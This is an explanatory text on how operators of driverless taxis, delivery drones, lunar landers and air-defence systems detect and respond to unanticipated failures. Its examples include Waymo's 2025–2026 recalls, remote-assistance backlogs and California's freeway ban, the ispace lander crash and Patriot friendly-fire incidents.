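Remote assistance is advice or confirmation from a supervisor at a distance. When a Waymo driverless taxi is unsure how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote team, but the team does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The number of staff needed depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to handle. Suppose a fleet has 800 vehicles, each vehicle requests help once an hour, and each request takes one minute. That is 800 minutes of work per hour, which occupies about 13 people (800 / 60). If each vehicle requests help ten times an hour, the work occupies about 133 people.

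Suppose the company has 20 people on duty, well above the usual 13, when requests rise tenfold to ten an hour per vehicle. Without a queue, each vehicle would drive for five minutes and then get one minute of help. But 20 people can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets help once every 40 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, gets help for one and waits in the queue for the other 34. At any moment about 100 vehicles are moving, 20 are getting help and 680 are waiting, so seven-eighths of the fleet is stopped even though no vehicle has broken down.

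Hiring 113 more people for a rare evening would be expensive. The company could instead reduce the number of requests, for example by letting one supervisor confirm for a whole district that the traffic lights are out. It could also answer the most urgent requests first. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than the staff shortage would. For instance, if one stopped vehicle blocks five others, answering it first frees all six.

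### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car also sends the remote team a request to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

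Waymo (2026) gives an account of the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

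Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's evidence of how the stops affected other people. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Seven reports described cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars from 2 pm to midnight, compared with six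 on the previous Saturday. The city warns that its records were never meant to measure such effects, and that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it did not cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Withdrawing a fleet takes time, so an operator has to decide to do it before the streets are full.

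### A foreseen event on an unforeseen scale

Waymo's advance model included dark traffic lights and small power cuts, but it misjudged how many cars would request confirmation at the same time. A car tested alone at a dark signal would have passed, even in a hundred consecutive tests. Checking the written limits would not have revealed the problem either, because dark signals were among the conditions the cars could handle. The warning sign was the total number of requests across the fleet, which no single car could measure.

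Waymo calls the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, while Smith describes the road conditions as unusual but foreseeable. The city had already seen part of the problem in June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The mayor eventually had to send a text message. Waymo could hardly have known when a substation would burn, but it had some evidence that its staff would struggle to answer everyone in an emergency.

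Koopman told Fortune (2025) that operational management had failed, not the cars' software. The staffing figures fit this view, but the two causes are hard to separate because the software's requests created the staff's work. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that the episode shows remote operation needs to be regulated.

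To reduce the backlog, Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and it lets them mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. Marking a region should reduce the load a great deal, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. If the software misreads a working signal as dead in a marked region, a person is less likely to catch the mistake.

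San Francisco's supervisors, who are the city's legislators, questioned Waymo in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Even if all 70 worked at once and each request took a minute, they could answer only 1.4 requests per car per hour. Waymo said it could add operators when demand rose, but did not say how many more staff it had hired. It also did not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, which could keep cars away from a fire before they needed help.

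SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, adds that Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how large an emergency would overwhelm the new arrangements.

In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked for more information on protecting passengers during disruptions, and in August it approved Waymo's updated safety plan, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

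### The July 2026 fireworks

Waymo's cars blocked streets again on 4 July 2026, between the request and the approval. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show that day, and that some were stuck behind the cars for over three hours afterwards. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars were stranded.

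The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed the disruption on severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of charge while they waited that evening, and crews had to tow them. Stopping to wait out a problem works only if the battery lasts longer than the wait.

The cars also held each other up. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) cites a report that a line of other Waymo cars sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waiting behind a stopped car is usually right, but not when that car can't move. Human drivers farther back slowly realised this and overtook the whole line.

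Waymo was only one cause of the jams. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions a larger crowd than expected and the number of private cars. Uber, whose letter blamed several obstructions on Waymo, has its own interest in the taxi market. But the mayor made a similar complaint in a letter described in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He wrote that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the show began, and later blocked travel lanes and trapped public shuttles.

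The two events had different triggers, so a blackout marker would have done little to help cars caught among crowds and road closures. But in both, many cars stopped close together and took longer than planned to clear. An alert based on the number of cars standing still in one district, whatever the reason, would probably have gone off in both. The fireworks were also scheduled in advance, so Waymo could have limited the number of cars nearby or withdrawn them early. It is unclear whether Waymo did some of this, but if it did, it was not enough.

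### Rehearsing the fallback

After the power cut, Koopman proposed a full-scale emergency exercise in San Francisco. Yoshida notes that American airports have to hold one every three years. Koopman considers such an exercise the only way to find out whether planners have missed an assumption. It might reveal, for example, that the list of hospital phone numbers is out of date. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises to test them.

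The delivery company could hold a small version of this drill on a quiet Sunday morning. It would tell every robot to stop and ask for help at the same moment, with staff on the streets to move any that got in the way. It would then record how long the last robot waited, how many blocked a ramp or doorway, and whether anyone answered the emergency phone. A power cut, a marathon and a faulty software update could all put the same load on the supervisors and the phone line, so the drill could help the company prepare without predicting the next emergency.

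## Learning from surprises after deployment

After a robot stops safely in front of something unexpected, the next robot in the fleet will be no better prepared for it unless somebody finds out what happened and changes the software or the plan. Waymo's driverless taxis offer the best public record of how well such changes work. American manufacturers have to notify a federal regulator of safety defects, and between December 2025 and November 2026 Waymo filed five notices about situations its cars had mishandled.

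### From the first report to the lifted restriction

Suppose builders hang clear plastic sheeting across a pavement, and one of the delivery company's robots drives into it. The company's response might go like this:

1. Somebody notices. The robot may record a bump, but if the plastic merely slides over it, the company may depend on a complaint from a passer-by.
2. An engineer decides whether the cause was a defect or a gap. A dirty camera is a defect. If nobody had considered transparent sheets, the advance model has a gap.
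3. The company restricts use, for example by keeping robots off streets with building work.
4. Engineers fix the system, perhaps by adding an ultrasonic sensor, which detects surfaces by sound.
5. Testers try the fix on the whole class of similar situations, such as glass doors and bus shelters, as well as on plastic sheeting.
6. The company lifts the restriction, preferably a few streets at a time.

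If the event could have injured someone, the company should restrict use before it knows the cause. The first diagnosis may be wrong, so the restriction should also be wider than the diagnosis suggests.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked about most of these steps when it investigated how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how Waymo learned of each incident, whether the car was within its operational design domain, whether Waymo grounded or restricted any cars, and what it did before returning them to service. It also asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is needed to work out the rate of violations, since twenty would be alarming in 1,000 encounters but might be better than human drivers manage in a million.

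### The arrival rate of surprises

An operator also needs to know whether surprises are becoming rarer. In Safe Autonomy's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes plotting surprises the way software engineers have plotted bugs for decades. Testers run a program every week, fix the bugs they find and plot the weekly count. When the count stays low, they can expect few bugs the next week too. Similarly, if surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about every hour after launch.

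Koopman counts only gaps in the requirements, such as a condition missing from the written domain or an event that nobody realised could take the vehicle outside that domain. A coding mistake does not count, because the engineers knew what the system was supposed to do. Somebody therefore has to investigate each incident before adding it to the total.

Takeovers, in which a supervisor takes control or the system calls for help, are easier to count. Koopman regards these counts as raw data, because a takeover can have many causes. Suppose that in April the delivery company fixes a wheel fault that had caused most of its calls for help, and also opens service in a new district.

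| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calls for help | 400 | 150 |
| Calls that revealed a gap | 10 | 30 |
| Gaps found without a call, from complaints and recordings | 5 | 15 |
| Surprises per 1,000 trips | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Calls for help fell by more than 60% while surprises tripled. A manager who looked only at calls would conclude that the service was ready to expand to another district. Takeover counts also omit surprises in which the robot continues with high confidence, and these may be the most dangerous. The counts depend on the supervisors as well, since a nervous supervisor intervenes more often than a relaxed one.

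The surprise rate also has weaknesses. It falls if staff stop looking for surprises, which is why Koopman wants companies to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. It also falls if engineers label gaps as defects, so someone outside the team should check a sample of those decisions. A blocked doorway and a near miss with a child count equally. A rising rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the streets have changed, and the operator has to find out which. Even a low rate can be hard to reduce further if the remaining surprises come from many different situations, each of them rare.

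### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software could do this, and it also had a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how the two came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

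Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it declared a recall, the formal American procedure for correcting a safety defect, although all 3,067 cars already had the new software. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

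This would probably count as a design mistake under Koopman's definition, since everyone at Waymo knew that cars must stop for school buses. But the advance model also covers how the system will behave, and that part became wrong when the software changed. The robot that stops recognising crutches after engineers retrain it for rain is an example of the same kind of gap. Replaying old encounters with school buses through the new release might have revealed the problem.

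The fix dealt with one of several causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases there since May 2025, so at least one may predate the August release. In Austin, the school district counted 20 violations by early December, and a district spokesperson told CBS News (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*) that the twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. According to Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, Waymo declined because it disagreed about the risk.

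A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Retuning how the software assesses impeding buses could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the error was the remote assistant's.

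In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said every car had the update. The rate of violations could still have fallen a good deal, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted nearly a year. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation. The number of encounters with stopped buses, which NHTSA requested in 2025, would help show whether the fix worked.

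### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

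The car identified the situation, so its sensors had worked, but its planned response was inadequate for one variant, deep water on a faster road. Slowing down may be enough for a large puddle, but a car that enters deep water can lose control even at reduced speed.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. It changed the cars' maps and added weather controls to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, while engineers worked on a permanent fix. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Because it used maps, the restriction itself relied on someone predicting where floods would be, and those predictions had gaps too.

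### An officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that Waymo traced the problem to software that stopped obeying an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight.

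Waymo had planned for officers directing traffic, and its cars constantly deal with things that pass out of view, but it had not anticipated the combination. When the car could no longer see the officer's signal, it treated the instruction as over. Uber's car in Tempe had a loosely similar weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. The company knows of no other collision with this cause. That is weak evidence that the problem was rare, because a car that sets off too early usually has nobody in its way.

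### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its staff had thought about roadworks, and one of its engineering directors pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo had also had an early warning in April 2024, when one of its cars pulled into a coned-off area by a freeway ramp in San Francisco and five more followed it into the closed road, along with some human drivers (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024).

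NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the main source for the events of 2026 up to June. For the autumn, the main source is a Reuters account of Waymo's filing for a second recall, 26E086, in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, and AutoSpies breaks down the entries by date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past a ramp-closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
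| 19 April | Five more entries of the same kind; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | All the driverless cars receive new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
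| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions for freeway driving to keep cars away from closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off by cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo attributed the May entries to two faults. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a missed variant, because "roadworks" was on the list but the software did not recognise some arrangements of signs and cones as roadworks. The second is a missed combination. Swerving away from a hazard is usually right, and so is staying out of a coned-off lane, but somebody has to decide what the car should do when it cannot do both.

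Koopman suspects that the underlying cause is Waymo's move to software that learns driving from examples. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* relays his comment to The Verge that Waymo has mishandled subtle details, such as the space between two cones, since that change. This would fit the pattern, but Waymo's filing describes the faults without attributing them to the way its software learns. The article adds that the same mistake is worse on a freeway. In a city, a car that can't interpret a scene can brake and request help, but at 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds that a remote assistant might need to answer.

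### Two disputed dates

Waymo's filing says the cars returned to the freeway on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the same day for Phoenix. Waymo may have resumed freeway driving in June without paying passengers, which would make both dates correct.

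The dates in November matter more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its order partly on three cars that entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A spokesman said this happened on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, but the recall filing lists three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. If these are the same three cars and the earlier date is right, they entered before the new limits of 6 November, so the entries are not evidence against those limits.

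More likely, there were two groups of three. The filing counts eight entries up to 6 November, which could include the Burlingame cars, and Waymo gave the later date for the other three even though it makes its limits look less effective. If so, Waymo tightened its limits the day after the first group, and they failed within three days. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

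The DMV's other incident took place on 6 November, when highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could clear debris. A Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars, and Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo's filing describes that improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and this incident did not involve one.

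### Does the fix cover the whole class?

An operator can define the class of situations too narrowly. After its cars entered closed freeways in Phoenix in April, Waymo looked for better ways to recognise freeway closures and respond to them. Those closures had been planned in advance, so the company could in principle put them on a map. Its cars in the Bay Area then drove between cones that marked closed lanes. These can look like separate problems with separate remedies to an engineer working from the cause, even though the public sees a driverless car in the roadworks both times.

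NHTSA's letter about school buses takes the wider approach. It defines the behaviour under investigation as passing a bus while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or finishing, or at any time when its stop arm is out. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so it covers both the mistaken "No" from Michigan and the software's error in registering that it was impeding a bus. A fix that removes only one of them is incomplete.

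The class could be wider. In most of Waymo's cases, the car had an instruction not to proceed from a person, sign or signal with authority, and it went ahead because the way looked open or because its software gave another aim priority. These cases include the school buses, the hidden officer, the coned-off lanes and the patrol cars on Interstate 280. If Waymo had asked in November 2025 where else its software might let another aim override an instruction not to proceed, it might have thought of freeway cones before the first entry in April, though that is easy to see afterwards. A class this wide also takes far longer to test, so an operator might use it to look for related problems and use a narrower one to decide when to lift a restriction.

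A fix needs to be tested on examples that the engineers who wrote it have not seen, since they may have fitted it to the ones they have. The delivery company could give its engineers 40 transparent obstacles to work with and have another team collect 60 different ones for the test. If the robot stops for all 60, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 5% on its failure rate for obstacles of that kind. This limit holds only if the 60 obstacles resemble those the robots will meet, and the second team has to judge whether they do.

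Results from the road provide a separate check. In the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes on three days, or about once every 13 days. At that rate, the chance of another 38 days without an entry would be about 5%, so after 38 clean days Waymo could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would take more than a year.

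Even a good result on this test can mislead, because the calculation is valid only if conditions stay the same, and a growing company deliberately changes them. The second recall counts entries only from 1 October, 64 days after the public restart in Phoenix. If there were none in those 64 days, Waymo passed the 38-day test and then had 11 entries in the next 40 days. The cars may have been driving more freeway miles by then, since Waymo had added Austin's freeways in September, and the roadworks may have been different in the autumn.

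### Narrow restrictions and broad ones

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman wrote that Waymo had three times applied a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents, first with school buses, then floods, then freeway closures. The limits of 6 November are a fourth example. Koopman concluded that such restrictions are hard to carry out because the company has to track real-world hazards in real time.

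The record supports this, at least for narrow restrictions. Waymo tried to keep its cars away from likely floods and freeway closures in April, and from closed lanes again in November, but each time more cars entered places they were meant to avoid. Keeping cars off freeways altogether doesn't require knowing where the roadworks are. The narrow limits may still have done some good, since nobody can count how many entries they prevented.

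Koopman also thinks that a company putting safety first would have started a rapid investigation and taken the cars out of service after the first entry on 11 April, though Waymo has not said whether it did anything like this. Stopping the whole service after every surprise would leave an operator little time to run it, since even the delivery company in the example above had 15 surprises in March. An operator could instead reserve the full response for events that might kill someone, and limit it to one type of road or one task. A short, broad restriction probably costs less than a narrow one followed by a recall.

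A fast local restriction would also have helped. Groups of five, seven and three entries each occurred on a single day, and the Burlingame cars were probably another group of three. If the entries within each group were into the same closure, Waymo could have avoided about 14 of the 24 entries by sending its other cars elsewhere after the first one. This estimate is rough because cars in the same group may have met different closures, and the reports do not date the other autumn entries individually.

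### Two drones and a crane

In a comparable accident on 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, flying one after the other, struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon paused deliveries in the area for about two days. It said that an internal review had found nothing wrong with the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had added visual inspections of the landscape for obstructions such as cranes.

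If the drones worked as designed, this was a gap rather than a defect. Any operator would list tall obstacles as a danger, but a crane is a variant that can appear overnight on a clear route, much as cones appear on a freeway. The second collision is a separate failure, because one drone had already hit the crane. An operator could hold back every aircraft on a route as soon as one stops reporting its position, even without knowing why it stopped.

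The inspections are a narrow restriction, and how well they work depends on timing. If someone inspects a route once a day, a crane put up at a random time stands for 12 hours on average before the next inspection. The delay would be shorter if crane companies reported their plans or if the drone had a sensor to detect cranes as it flies. The sensor would also detect obstacles that nobody reports.

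### Fewer injuries and an imminent hazard

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites independent analyses that also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the cars' crash rate per million miles is falling. California's regulator nevertheless called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

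Both can be true, because the crash figures are an average over all the driving and the regulator's finding concerns a small part of it. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and a driverless fleet has 5. If the fleet then enters closed roadworks 50 times over the same distance, and one entry in ten ends in a serious crash, its total doubles to 10. That is still 90% fewer than human drivers would have, but road workers may be the victims in half of those crashes.

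Waymo's record also provides little evidence about how dangerous these entries are. Its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but that was before it offered the public freeway rides. None of the 11 entries in the autumn caused a collision, but with so few entries, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision is about 24% per entry.

A regulator can also act on a hazard before it injures anyone and appears in crash statistics. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict part of a company's service. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, but the company stopped its driverless freeway service in other states as well.

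Because of the order, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are safer there overall, a few of those passengers will be hurt as a result. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two risks, such as how often human drivers enter closed freeway lanes. But Waymo's cars had kept entering closed lanes after a recall and several sets of limits, so the DMV had good reason to doubt the next fix until it saw evidence. It wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, a much wider class than lanes closed off by cones.

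## Spacecraft and weapons, where few realistic trials are possible

Delivery robots and driverless taxis meet thousands of situations a day, so operators who watch them can find many gaps in what they anticipated. A company that lands spacecraft on the Moon may get only one attempt every year or two. After one successful landing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure would still be 95%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. An army can test a weapon more often, but a test range has no real enemy and much less traffic than a war.

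### The loss of ispace's first lander

The Japanese company ispace launched its first lunar lander in December 2022. The lander reached lunar orbit and completed all eight milestones that came before landing. A month after the landing attempt, ispace (2023) published an account of what went wrong.

The trouble began on the ground. After completing its critical design review in February 2021, ispace changed the landing site. It ran many simulations of the landing, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the lander's route. On 26 April 2023, the descent went as follows:

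1. At 00:40 Japanese time, the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres.
2. It passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the rim of a crater that Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies as Atlas. The ground dropped away, so the altitude reading rose sharply. The reading was correct.
3. The software compared the reading with its own estimate of the altitude. The difference was larger than engineers had expected, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and rejected its readings from then on.
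4. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 kilometres above the surface.
5. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

The last 5 kilometres would have taken 83 minutes at 1 metre per second. A fall from that height in lunar gravity takes a little over a minute and ends at roughly 450 kilometres per hour.

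The engineers had added the filter to protect the lander from a faulty altitude sensor, but they had not foreseen that a correct reading could look like a fault. Orbiting spacecraft had mapped the crater years earlier, so the information was available. Like the Ariane 5 rocket, the lander met conditions that its engineers had not checked the design against. An STPA team might have found the problem by asking when rejecting a reading would be unsafe, though that question is easier to think of after the crash.

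The eight completed milestones were little help in predicting whether the lander would complete the ninth, because none required it to measure its height above rough ground. ispace promised to simulate a wider range of landing conditions for its next missions. Its second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and the company traced that crash to a rangefinder that delivered valid readings too late. Each attempt revealed one serious problem, and the attempts were two years apart.

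### Anomalies on seven spacecraft

Long missions provide more evidence than a single landing. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, staff file an "Incident/Surprise/Anomaly" report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if nothing is broken. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, classified 199 critical reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999.

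Staff resolved 61 of the anomalies (31%) by changing procedures or documentation, 45 by changing software on the ground, and 44 by changing software on the spacecraft. Roughly a third of those 44 changes involved a new requirement, something the software had not previously been required to do. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, covers 189 critical reports and counts 11 new requirements among 44 changes (25%). It left five changes unclassified, which may explain the difference. By either count, only about 6% or 7% of the critical anomalies led to a new requirement for the spacecraft's software.

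Of the 11 new requirements, seven dealt with rare events, four made up for hardware failures or limitations, and none corrected an old requirement. On one spacecraft, for example, an unexpected release of debris interfered with the system that worked out its position, so engineers made the software tolerate a temporary loss of vision. On another, two redundant units failed, which overloaded a message queue and restarted the computer.

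Staff also wrote a new procedure or updated an old one in 41 cases. Together with the cases that led to new software requirements, these make 52 to 56 in which the team extended or revised its plans, or a little over a quarter of the critical anomalies. This is only a rough estimate of how many anomalies came from coverage gaps, because some of the updates may have corrected mistakes, and some changes to ground software may have filled gaps that the classification does not show. In eight other cases, the software behaved correctly but staff had expected something else, so the gap was in their understanding of the system.

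Only 36 of the 199 anomalies (18%) occurred during critical phases such as launch, entering orbit or landing. These phases often make up a small part of a mission, so anomalies may still have been more frequent per hour during them.

Lutz and Mikulski thought the 11 cases would have been hard to prevent before launch, because the missing requirements involved subtle or unexpected circumstances. They still recommended thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning. Their figures come from one laboratory and are more than twenty years old, and newer data on causes are less detailed. The space magazine ROOM (2025) examined in-orbit anomalies that led to insurance losses between 2004 and 2023. It attributes 13% to design errors and 12% to poor quality control, but could not separate the two for another 44%.

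### What mission teams do instead

A mission team that cannot practise the real event many times tries to ensure that the spacecraft can survive surprises. Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they switch off unneeded equipment, keep their power supply and radio link working, and wait for instructions. In six of the cases Lutz and Mikulski studied, safe mode or another automatic protection responded to an anomaly, and engineers then wrote a new requirement to prevent a repeat. Safe mode works well in orbit, where a spacecraft can wait for days while people work out what happened. It is least useful during landing, the phase where the team has least experience, because a lander near the ground has no time to wait.

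Teams also include spare fuel, power and time. These margins help when an estimate is somewhat wrong, but they could not have saved ispace's lander. Each second of hovering takes as much thrust as slowing the lander by 1.6 metres per second, so staying up for 83 minutes would have taken nearly five times the braking needed to come down from a low orbit.

As another precaution, engineers send commands and software in stages. They often upload new software shortly before each phase of a mission so that they can use what they learned in the previous one. They test each update first, and such system testing accounted for 29% of the critical anomalies. They also prepare commands for emergencies that may never happen. One team wrote a command in case of excessive pressure and later needed it to close a leaking valve.

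Being able to change a spacecraft's software after launch helps even when nobody predicted the problem. In 1999, Deep Space 1 lost the sensor that determined its orientation, and engineers reprogrammed its camera to serve as a replacement.

Before a critical phase, flight controllers rehearse on a simulator while colleagues introduce faults without warning, such as a dead sensor or a lost radio link. These rehearsals can show whether procedures exist and whether people know them. In 17 of the 199 anomalies, staff had a suitable procedure but did not use it.

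But the colleagues can introduce only faults they have thought of. If they had made ispace's simulated altitude sensor fail, the filter would probably have worked, and the team would have trusted it more. To expose the flaw, they would have had to simulate a working sensor over an accurate model of the crater.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers can classify an approaching object and fire at it largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

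Patriot batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because it appeared to be an enemy one. The board warns that the incidents involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish their exact causes.

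It did find that the Patriot's software, displays and operating rules poorly suited the conditions. The largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, in which people would have little time to decide, and crews had learned to trust the software. But over 30 days the Patriots faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills crews needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied.

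Planners also tended to assume that air-defence systems shared their data, but a Patriot battery could be operating largely alone, sometimes with only a weak link to its battalion headquarters.

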